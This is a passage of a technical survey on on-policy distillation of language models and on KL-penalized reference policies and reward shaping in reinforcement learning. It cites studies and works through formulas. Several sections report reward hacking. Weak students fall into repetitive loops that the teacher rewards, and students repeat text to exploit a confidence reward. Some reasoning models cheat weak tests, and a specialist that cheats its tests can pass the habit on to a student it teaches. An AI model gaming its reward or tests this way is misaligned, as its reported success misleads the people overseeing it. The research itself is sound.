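In Lu's replication, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. Lu estimated that reaching 70% by training on more recorded answers would take 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether generating those answers is included. This estimate assumes an earlier trend would have continued.

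In a more direct comparison of the two methods, Lu trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had needed 70, and the total computation was 50 to 100 times lower. Like the reduction from kickstarting, this leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. Lu's explanation is that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, while distillation only has to copy the strategy that the search found.

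The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Lu trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of a company's internal documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Lu then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on ordinary chat prompts, which brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the document score further, to 41%.

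### Many specialists, one student

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several laboratories use on-policy distillation to train their main models, including Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5. Developers often use it to merge specialists. They train separate copies of a model in areas such as mathematics and coding, then have all of them teach one student.

DeepSeek used more than ten teachers in this way for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, each with 250 billion parameters. Each prompt goes to exactly one teacher, so extra teachers add no scoring work. The software loads each teacher into GPU memory only when needed.

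DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which makes the updates less noisy. Most other large systems score only the token the student wrote, according to *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026). That paper also cites a study in which well-tuned training on recorded answers matched multi-teacher distillation, and merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. So combining specialists into one model may not require the student to learn from its own answers.

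### When copying the teacher lowers the student's success

A teacher's probabilities describe what it would do next if it were also writing the rest of the answer, but the student has to finish the answer itself. Suppose a problem has a short, clever solution and a long, routine one. The teacher picks the short one 90% of the time, and the student picks it 20% of the time. The student succeeds in 20% of its attempts at the short solution and 60% of its attempts at the long one, so its overall success rate is 52%.

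Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, worked out how one small update changes the student's prospects. They define the advantage A of an action as the student's success rate if it takes that action and then finishes alone, minus its current success rate. Here A is −0.32 for the short solution and +0.08 for the long one. After an update of size η toward the teacher, using a forward KL, the average advantage of the student's choice is

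η / (1 + η) × (average of A under the teacher)

The teacher's average is 0.9 × (−0.32) + 0.1 × 0.08 = −0.28, so the update lowers the student's success rate. It would do so even if the teacher solved the problem every time. When the teacher's usual choice works well for the student, the average is positive and the update raises the success rate.

Their alternative, AOPD, multiplies the weight of each teacher action by its advantage. The average then becomes

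η × (average of A²) / (1 + η × average of A)

which is never negative if η is small enough. At η = 0.5, the example gives:

| Update | Student picks the short solution | Student succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 52% |
| Toward the teacher | 43% | 43% |
| Weighted by advantage | 7% | 57% |

The formulas describe only a single update. Over many updates, a student that kept copying might eventually learn to finish the short solution too, and then do better than 57%. AOPD steers the student away from that solution for as long as the student can't finish it.

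AOPD estimates each advantage from the student's ordinary answers and their final rewards, because measuring it directly would require the student to write new endings for every alternative token. When an answer succeeds, the update raises the probability of its tokens, most strongly where the teacher also favoured them, and lowers the probability of the teacher's alternatives. The update does the reverse when an answer fails.

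Sabbaghi and colleagues tested whether a teacher's choices help by replacing one token in each of 512 answers to mathematics problems by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used the first choice of a 4-billion-parameter teacher as the replacement, then let the student finish. At the point where the models disagreed most, the swap turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and did the reverse in 9.8%. Two separate attempts by the same student would also differ about equally often in each direction, so the teacher's token seems to have made no net difference.

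Even so, full distillation from this teacher raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to about 32%, so the harmful case in the theorem, while possible, did not dominate here. GRPO reached 22.3% and AOPD reached 35.0%.

### Loops that score well

Lu calls the reward "unhackable" because a low KL always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. This claim holds for a student that can match its teacher exactly, since no policy has a higher average reward than the teacher's own. A weaker student can end up producing text that scores well for bad reasons.

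Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a successful pair of models with one that collapsed. In the first, a model called JustRL taught the model from which its developers had trained it. In the second, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no training on instructions. The results are for AIME problems from 2024 to 2026:

| Model | Correct | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
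| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher, Qwen3-4B, almost never writes endless or repetitive answers, yet it gave them high rewards. Before training began, Cui and colleagues ranked the second student's answers by average reward per token. The top tenth were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. This is probably because once a sentence has appeared five times, a sixth is easy to predict, so the teacher gives it a high probability too. Similarly, in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, after a few empty replies, Mixtral predicted that more were likely.

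Suppose a weak student that attempts real reasoning loses 0.05 nats per token, or 150 nats over 3,000 tokens. A student that falls into a loop may lose a few nats entering it and almost none afterwards. With a discount of zero, training doesn't reward the student for steering toward a loop in advance, but once it is in one, each repeat avoids the penalties that other text incurs.

This is reward hacking, and an ordinary KL penalty toward the initial student, with a beta of 0.001, did not prevent it. Even a larger beta might not have helped much, because the collapsed student's answers were still highly probable under the initial model.

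Two changes helped without altering the teacher. Ignoring answers that hit the length limit raised average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already trained on example answers raised it to 16.4%. These experiments tested only small models on mathematics. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* concludes that distillation works when the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities the student lacks. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures compatibility by how much the models' most likely next tokens overlap, and treats low overlap as a sign that the teacher's scores will be less usable for the student.

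### Scores that fade along the student's own text

A teacher's scores can also become less informative as an answer gets longer. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin AIME problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. When the teacher gives many tokens similar probabilities, its scores do little to distinguish better tokens from worse ones.

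In training with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, raising the length limit from 9,000 to 39,000 tokens lowered the student's AIME 2026 score from 32.1% to 30.0%. Adding a reward for tokens that left the teacher more confident about the next token raised the score at 39,000 tokens to 34.9%, but lowered it from 32.9% to 27.5% at a limit of 3,000 tokens. When the extra reward was ten times as strong, the student learned to repeat itself, which made the teacher confident but didn't solve the problem. Students had thus learned to exploit two different rewards based on a teacher's probabilities by repeating themselves.

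A teacher's uncertainty causes trouble even when it is justified, for instance where a proof could continue in several ways. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, trained a simple student to choose among 80 options. The student's most probable option changed about 7 times during training with a confident teacher and 84 times with an uncertain one. In language models, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens came at points of high uncertainty, but only 6.8% of the distilled student's did. Adding a forward KL at those points preserved more variety and raised by 5 percentage points the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter student solved at least once in eight attempts.

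### Adding a checker

A checkable task reward could correct the teacher's scores, and some developers combine the two. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash's training can mix token rewards from its teachers with outcome rewards. But adding the two does not reliably work. Sabbaghi and colleagues proved that, for any fixed weight on the teacher term, there is a task where a small update on the combined objective lowers the student's success, even though the teacher is better than the student. In their AIME 2024 test, a method that adds GRPO to distillation scored 25.0%, well below distillation alone.

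In *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the checker to set the direction of each update and the teacher to set its size. They keep only the positive token rewards in a correct answer and only the negative ones in a wrong answer. In a wrong answer containing "7 × 3 = 21", the penalty of 3.00 on "7" would remain, while the small rewards for "×" and "21" would become zero. This removed the reward from about half of all tokens.

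A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 47.8% on six mathematics benchmarks with plain distillation, 47.7% with GRPO added and 49.1% with the checker's filter. The teacher scored 50.4%. Reversing the filter, so that it kept exactly the rewards it had previously removed, lowered the student's score to 44.6%, still above its original 42.0%.

*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, casts doubt on how much the checker matters. It replaced each reward with +1 or −1 and again tested both the filter that agreed with the checker and its reverse. For one pair of models, the first gave 54.4% and the second 55.1%. The other pairs also showed little difference. Both filters keep only updates that move the student toward the teacher, which may be why reversing the filter did so little harm. The earlier study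 kept the size of each reward, and the two studies used different teachers, but neither explains the conflict.

### Whether the reward has to be a KL divergence

The same experiments show that the student can learn without the logarithms. Each token received a reward of +1 if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and −1 if the teacher gave it a lower one. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 65.1% on mathematics with these rewards and 64.1% with the usual rewards. The two kinds of reward gave nearly equal results on code.

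Most tokens were also unnecessary. When the team rewarded only the tokens that the teacher considered more than about 2.2 times as likely as the student did, which were under 1.5% of the total, the student scored 64.5%. When they instead gave every token +1, including those that the teacher considered much less likely, the score fell to 40.3%. Their explanation is that the student keeps returning to similar situations, and the sign of the reward flips if it overshoots, so the reward doesn't have to specify how far to move each time.

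The KL form is therefore optional, but closeness to the teacher is still the objective. Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the +1 and −1 updates follow the gradient that reduces

Σ |π_teacher(y) − π_student(y)|

which is another measure of the distance between two policies.

The simpler reward also makes teachers easier to combine. In one test with a mathematics teacher and a coding teacher, the team trained on a token when both teachers agreed on the direction of the update, or when the other teacher did not strongly disagree with the specialist for that prompt. This raised a coding score to 32.9%, from 27.9% when each prompt went to only one teacher, without lowering the mathematics scores.

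### An anchor or a goal

On-policy distillation fits the formula for anchored training as well as the formula for a new goal. Let π_start be the student before distillation. Over whole answers written by the student,

average of log(π_teacher / π_student) = average of log(π_teacher / π_start) − KL(π_student ‖ π_start)

The right-hand side is ordinary KL-penalized training with a beta of 1. The reference is the starting model, and the reward is higher for text that the teacher is more likely to write than the starting model is. Tilting the reference by this reward gives the teacher.

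Whether the teacher serves as an anchor or specifies the goal depends on where it came from. Lu used the original Qwen3-8B to restore skills that training on company documents had damaged. This was anchoring, because the teacher kept the student close to known behaviour. When specialists teach a student things it has rarely done, they specify the goal. Developers have usually trained these specialists on task rewards, so those rewards still shape the student indirectly, along with any flaws. If a coding specialist has learned to cheat its tests, it gives cheating a high probability, and the student can earn reward for cheating even if its own code is never tested.

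## Whether a reference policy avoids the distortions of shaping

A distilled student gets its whole reward from its teacher. In the earlier systems, the agent had a task reward as well as a reference to guide it, so the anchor could distort the task by changing which policy was optimal, as a shaping reward can. Whether it did depends on where the reference entered training and whether its influence ended.

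| System | Where the reference enters | Does its influence end? | Does it change the optimum? | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | Starting weights | Yes | No | The trained network lost the variety of human play |
| Minecraft agent | Starting weights and an auxiliary loss | The loss falls to about a seventh of its first weight | Slightly | Without the loss, the agent forgot skills it had not yet used |
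| DQfD on Atari | Demonstrations kept in the data, with a margin loss | No | Yes, where the demonstrator erred | Agents copied a poor player's mistakes |
| Kickstarting | Auxiliary loss | Yes, if the weight fades to zero | Not after that | With a constant weight, the student stalled near its teacher's level |
| AlphaStar | Starting weights, a KL loss and rewards for following a human plan | No | Yes | A later agent collected the plan rewards but skipped the plan's critical items |
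| Diplodocus | Penalty on moves during search | No | Very little for its own moves | It can miss strong moves that people rarely make |
| Door-opening robot hand | KL penalty in the reward | No | Yes | An overconfident reference made the agent worse than the reference itself |
| Language models trained on preferences | Starting weights and a KL penalty in the reward | No | Yes | Summarizers learned to copy whole sentences |
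| Reasoning models without a penalty | Starting weights | Yes | No | Agents cheated on weak tests |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities are the reward | No | The teacher replaces the task reward | Weak students fell into repetition |

For an auxiliary loss, the fourth column refers to the policy that training settles on, because Czarnecki and colleagues proved that such updates do not in general follow any single objective.

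Some systems had problems even though their optimum stayed the same. Reasoning models trained on the task reward alone can still cheat, because the optimal policy for a flawed test includes cheating. An unchanged optimum also helps only if training reaches it.

### Starting values and potentials

Starting weights and potential-based shaping both leave the optimum unchanged, and for simple learners such shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents that keep their values in a table. One starts at Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other gets no shaping reward but starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

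Suppose that both agents have had the same experience and have so far changed each entry by the same amount. If the shaped agent's values are now Q, the other agent's are Q + Φ. After the next transition, each agent corrects its value for (s, a) in proportion to an error:

shaped agent: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

unshaped agent: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

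Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so we can move it outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. The tables therefore keep changing by the same amounts. In any state, the second agent's values are all higher by Φ(s), so the differences between actions are the same for both agents. Agents that choose actions based on these differences behave identically, even if they sometimes act at random.

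A potential therefore acts as an initial value estimate that is gradually replaced as the agent learns. For an action that ends the episode, a learning rate of 0.1 means each update keeps 90% of the old value, so after 50 updates the initial estimate makes up only 0.5% of the current one.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the effect of making the guess permanent. Their students judged each action by its immediate reward plus the teacher's value for the next state, instead of learning their own value for that state. This amounts to assuming the teacher will take over after one move. The students improved on their teachers, but those with weak teachers did not reach the best policy.

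### Potentials from demonstrations

A potential that depends only on the state can favour a place but not an action. To use demonstrations, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, gave potentials to pairs of states and actions in 2015:

Φ(s, a) = the largest exp(−d²/2) over all demonstrated states where the expert took action a

Here d is the distance between the agent's state and the demonstrated one, after scaling each variable. The potential is 1 for an action that the expert took in exactly this state. It falls to 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action.

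With these potentials, the agent must add each action's potential back to its learned value before it chooses, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Suppose the demonstrated action is worth 1.0 and has a potential of 0.8, while another action is worth 0.5 and has a potential of zero. Shaping subtracts each action's potential from its value, which leaves 0.2 and 0.5, so an agent that compared these numbers would avoid the demonstrated action. In a table, adding the potential back is again equivalent to starting the values at Φ(s, a). Demonstrations used this way can speed up learning without the lasting bias of DQfD's margin loss.

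In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) started from an old policy instead of recordings. The simplest potential is the probability the old policy assigns to the action, but it gives little guidance from step to step. If the old policy is deterministic and two successive actions both match it, each has a potential of 1, so the shaping reward at a discount of 0.99 is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Brys and colleagues found that this potential worked poorly.

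They instead defined a bonus equal to the old policy's probability for the action, and used Harutyunyan's method to convert it into a potential. The agent learns a second table Φ, which settles where

Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γ × average of Φ(s′, a′)

One test of shaping with an old policy used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The old policy came from a version where the car moves along one axis, and the new task had two. Shaping sped up learning even when the old policy had trained for only 25 episodes, about half as many as it needed. In that case, a rival method that took the old policy's action with a shrinking probability did worse than learning without the old policy.

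The equation for Φ shows why this conversion does not protect the optimum. Rearranging it gives

γ × average of Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = bonus

Once the second table has converged, the shaping reward equals the original bonus on average. The agent is then training on the task reward plus that bonus again, with no guarantee that the optimal policy is unchanged. Harutyunyan's group argued that starting Φ at zero avoided any bias, but Behboudian and colleagues showed that the bias at each step is the current Φ, not the initial one.

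An experiment on a grid of four squares confirmed this. The advice rewarded moves away from the goal, and the agent did not settle on the best route, even with more exploration. Adding the current Φ back before each choice restored the right policy, but then even good advice slowed learning.

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and, in a second table A, the long-run value of following the advice. It picks the action with the highest

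Q(s, a) + ξ × A(s, a)

where ξ falls from 1 to 0. Bahrpeyma notes that under the method's conditions the agent converges to an optimal policy even when the advice is misleading. In the experiments, PIES overcame the bad advice and learned faster with good advice, both on a larger grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. But the team tuned the fading to the advice, over 5 episodes for the bad advice on the small grid and 50 for the good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance, and would have to try several schedules, as the kickstarting team did.

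### Actions the agent never tries

All these guarantees assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Suppose the demonstrated action is worth 0.5 and another is worth 1, but the agent's initial estimates are 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the other. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate never tries the better one, because its estimate for the demonstrated action falls only to 0.5, which is still above 0.

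If the agent instead acts at random on 10% of its visits to the state, it tries the better action on 5% of them. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for that action passes 0.5 on the seventh try, after about 140 visits. An agent that stops exploring before then keeps copying the demonstrator, even though its reward doesn't favour doing so.

A potential that is too low can also slow learning badly, or even prevent the agent from reaching a goal, because it acts like low starting values. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when values start below their true level, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When they start too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially. High starting values make the agent try everything, because the estimated value of each action falls after the agent takes it, which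 makes untried actions look better.

Wiewiora's theorem applies to tabular learning, where updating one state doesn't change the others. In a neural network, an update can change values and action probabilities in every state. The network can lose a good starting policy before that policy becomes useful, as in NetHack, or keep lagging long after the reference is removed, as did the kickstarted student whose loss faded most slowly. A temporary anchor can therefore greatly change what a large network learns, even though it doesn't change the optimum.

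### A shortcut that the reference rarely takes

A KL penalty that never fades does change the optimum. Suppose that an agent comes to a fork where the reference takes a shortcut 1% of the time, and that the shortcut brings 1 more unit of task reward than the long way round. The task reward alone would make the agent take the shortcut every time. Under the penalty, the best odds of taking it are

(0.01 / 0.99) × exp(1/beta)

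| Beta | How often the optimal policy takes the shortcut | Average task reward lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.97 |
| About 0.22 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

The optimal policy takes the two routes equally often at beta = 1/log 99. At larger values it mostly follows the reference's usual route, and at smaller values it mostly takes the better one. The agent can therefore lose nearly all of the gain or almost none of it, depending on the choice of beta.

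The loss also has a ceiling. Write R for a policy's average task reward, "best" for the policy with the highest R, and "opt" for the optimum under the penalty. By definition, opt does at least as well as best on the penalized objective:

R(opt) − beta × KL(opt ‖ reference) ≥ R(best) − beta × KL(best ‖ reference)

KL(opt ‖ reference) is never negative, so

R(best) − R(opt) ≤ beta × KL(best ‖ reference)

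At the fork, the best policy always takes the shortcut, so its KL divergence from the reference is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. With beta = 0.1, the penalty can reduce the expected return by at most 0.46, and the actual loss is far smaller. This bound is large when the best policy needs many choices that the reference rarely makes, because their KL divergences add up. It is infinite if the reference never makes one of those choices.

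By the same algebra, the loss from a shaping reward cannot exceed the extra shaping reward the agent collects over the best policy. For the bicycle, that extra reward grew with every lap.

A potential can't repair the distortion at the fork, because potential-based shaping leaves the optimum unchanged even when the objective includes a KL penalty. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. A designer can therefore combine a potential to speed up learning with a KL penalty to restrain the policy. Adamczyk and colleagues add that no other kind of shaping reward has this property. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a small bonus may leave the best action unchanged, but the optimum under a KL penalty is an exact set of probabilities, and any bonus that isn't potential-based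 shifts some of them.

An auxiliary loss that never fades has a similar drawback. In experiments by Czarnecki and colleagues, the scores of student policies that copied flawed teachers rose at first and then fell, because a rough copy did better than one that reproduced every mistake.

### Nothing to collect by going in circles

The penalty can keep an agent from a good route, but it can't give the agent a reason to ride in circles for profit as the bicycle did. In any state, the term it adds to the reward is on average beta times

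average under π of log( π_ref(a|s) / π(a|s) )

The logarithm of a number x is never more than x − 1, so this average is at most

Σ π(a|s) × [ π_ref(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1 ] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The KL penalty is zero only when the agent's policy matches the reference policy, and otherwise it reduces the reward. Summed over an episode, with or without a discount, these penalties can't increase the agent's total reward. An agent that repeats a loop incurs the same penalty on every lap, or none if it copies the reference exactly. If it still repeats the loop, the cause must be the task reward or penalties that it avoids by staying there.

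The agent can still gain reward on a single step. Suppose the reference chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the policy picks the first 90% of the time. The agent gains log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61 nats, when it picks the second action and loses 0.59 nats when it picks the first, for an average loss of 0.37 nats. To collect the gain more often, the agent would have to pick the second action more often, which would shrink the gain.

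This protection depends on the exact form of the penalty. Brys and colleagues defined a bonus equal to the old policy's probability of the chosen action, which is never negative. In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of −1, and the bonus can be as high as 1. With the plain bonus, an agent that kept matching the old policy could cancel the negative reward for each step and have no incentive to reach the goal.

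Rewarding the agent with log π_ref alone, without subtracting log π, can also give it a reason to shorten or prolong episodes. If the reference picks between two actions with equal probability, the agent receives −0.69 per step whichever it takes, so it gains by ending the episode early. With continuous actions, the reward can be positive. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre, and log 4 is about 1.4. By prolonging the episode, an agent could collect up to that much on every extra step for each dimension of its action. The full KL penalty avoids both problems because an agent that copies the reference always gets zero.

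Centa and Preux used log π_ref as a bonus for simulated walking robots. With the bonus alone, the robots did no better than with random actions, which they attribute to noisy estimates. Adding an auxiliary loss made training work on some robots, including a humanoid. But much of the humanoid's advantage arose because the reference-policy term made its actions less random, which reduced the task's penalty for using force. This had little to do with the reference policy's skill. When Centa and Preux scaled the force penalty down to a hundredth, the advantage disappeared.

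### Short episodes and familiar states

The penalty can still make an agent prefer one state to another. Suppose that the agent can finish now for a reward of 1 or take ten more steps for a reward of 2, and that one wrong choice along the way leaves it with nothing. Without randomness in the environment or discounting, the penalized value of going on is

V = beta × log( average under the reference of exp(reward/beta) )

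If the reference makes the right choice 20% of the time at each step, it completes all ten steps about once in 10 million attempts. With beta = 0.1, V is then 0.39, and the agent does better to finish now. If the reference makes the right choice 95% of the time, V is 1.95 and the agent does better to continue. The penalty therefore favours short episodes only when longer ones require actions the reference rarely takes. An agent that can do the task by following the reference incurs no penalty, however long it takes.

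Few measurements of this effect exist. Penalising a student for disagreeing with its teacher at later steps steers it towards states where the two agree, but Czarnecki and colleagues measured returns and closeness to the teacher, not episode length. Their penalty is a cross-entropy rather than a KL divergence, so even a perfect copy of a teacher that picks one of two actions 90% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.33 on each step. The method therefore favours ending episodes early.

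Language models provide some evidence about familiar states, though none of it comes from a clean test. The repetitive students in Cui and colleagues' distillation experiments and Cohen and colleagues' silent agent both settled into patterns they could continue with almost no added KL divergence. Circling can therefore return under a KL term, because an agent that keeps circling may incur little further penalty.

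These answers and conversations did not get shorter. Models trained by He and colleagues wrote needlessly long answers once the starting model was no longer a reference, which hints that a reference can shorten answers. But long answers may have scored well with the reward model, and the penalty may have limited that exploit without favoring brevity in general.

### The reward hidden in a reference

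The reference can also add a goal of its own. Suppose that it is soft-optimal for some reward r₀, which means that it maximizes r₀ plus an entropy bonus for varied actions, with weight beta₀. Its probabilities then have the form

π_ref(a|s) = exp( (Q₀(s, a) − V₀(s)) / beta₀ )

where Q₀(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + γ × average of V₀(s′). Taking logarithms gives

beta₀ × log π_ref(a|s) = r₀(s, a) + γ × average of V₀(s′) − V₀(s)

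The last two terms are a potential-based shaping reward with V₀ as the potential. Now split the KL penalty into its two parts. The part −beta × log π is an entropy bonus. The other part is

beta × log π_ref(a|s) = (beta/beta₀) × [ r₀(s, a) + a potential-based term ]

By Adamczyk and colleagues' theorem, the potential-based term does not affect the optimum. Training on a reward r with a KL penalty therefore has the same optimum as training on

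r + (beta/beta₀) × r₀

with an entropy bonus of weight beta. The penalty adds the reference's own reward to the task reward, and a larger beta gives it more weight.

Adamczyk and colleagues use this to reuse old solutions. Suppose an agent has learned to reach one goal in a maze, and the goal then moves. The agent can train on the difference between the new and old rewards, with the old solution as its reference, and the result is optimal for the new reward. Residual Q-learning does not even need the old reward. As *MEReQ* (2024) describes it, the method starts from an existing policy and an extra reward, and finds the best policy for the unknown old reward plus the extra one. It learns only the difference between the new and old action values.

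If the reference was learned for the same task, then r₀ equals r and the penalty does not compete with the task. The optimum is the one for r alone with a smaller entropy bonus, of weight

1 / (1/beta + 1/beta₀)

Suppose the reference policy is optimal for the task reward plus an entropy bonus. The optimal policy under a KL penalty toward that reference is then the one that would be optimal with a smaller entropy weight. If the entropy and KL weights are both 0.5, the smaller weight is 0.25. At a fork where the shortcut is worth 1 more than the other route, the reference takes the shortcut 88% of the time, and the optimal policy under the penalty takes it 98% of the time. A reference that is right on average but somewhat random therefore does not pull the trained policy away from the goal.

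A reference that takes the same shortcut only 1% of the time has the opposite effect. The log π_ref term lowers the shortcut's reward by beta × log 99, or about 4.6 × beta, relative to the long way round. This penalty is the same whatever people's reason for avoiding the shortcut. If they avoid it because it runs through somebody's garden, the penalty supplies part of the goal that the designer left out. But if they just haven't noticed it, the reward penalizes the shortcut as if they disliked it.

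The human reference in the driving experiments also passed on both welcome caution and mistakes. So an anchor can carry information about what to achieve as well as how to achieve it, but the probabilities don't show which of the reference's habits express a goal.

### References that are optimal for nothing simple

Few real reference policies come from solving a single task with an entropy bonus. A network trained by imitation, for example, combines the habits of many people with its own errors. One might object that such a policy isn't optimal for anything, so the penalty can't be adding a reward that the policy was maximizing.

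Strictly speaking, the objection is false. Adamczyk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. One such reward is beta₀ × log π_ref(a|s). But because a hidden reward always exists, its existence explains almost nothing, and it may only list what the reference tends to do in every state. The useful claim is that r₀ has a short description, such as "arrive safely and don't hurry", which would also apply in situations the reference has never encountered.

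Combining demonstrators who have different goals can produce a reference policy that has none. If half the demonstrators in a corridor always walk to the left end and half always walk to the right, a network that sees only the current position learns to step each way with equal probability. That policy is soft-optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, so an agent anchored to it learns nothing about either end. Giving the network a memory of earlier steps, or a plan as in AlphaStar, would let it distinguish the two goals.

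The hidden reward can also come from a defect in the network. The door-opening agents' reference policy was overconfident, so in states that no demonstration covered, its log-probabilities strongly favored particular hand movements, though no person had expressed that preference.

*MEReQ* lets people correct an existing policy that captures only part of the goal. A person watches the policy act and steps in when it does something unwanted. The method infers an extra reward from these interventions and uses residual Q-learning to adjust the policy. It still assumes that the existing policy is soft-optimal for a reward worth keeping.

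A change in the environment separates goals from habits even when r₀ is simple. The potential-based term in the reference's log-probability uses the average of V₀(s′) in the environment where the reference was learned. If an action now leads somewhere else, the term no longer cancels out, and it adds

γ × ( average of V₀(s′) under the old transitions − average of V₀(s′) under the new ones )

to the reward for that action. Suppose that a robot's reference takes a lift because it leads to the top floor, where the robot's work is. If the lift now goes only to the basement, the penalty still favours taking it. A designer who knew r₀ could train a new policy for the top floor, but the reference's probabilities don't determine r₀. They fit a robot that values the top floor, and they fit one that just likes taking the lift.
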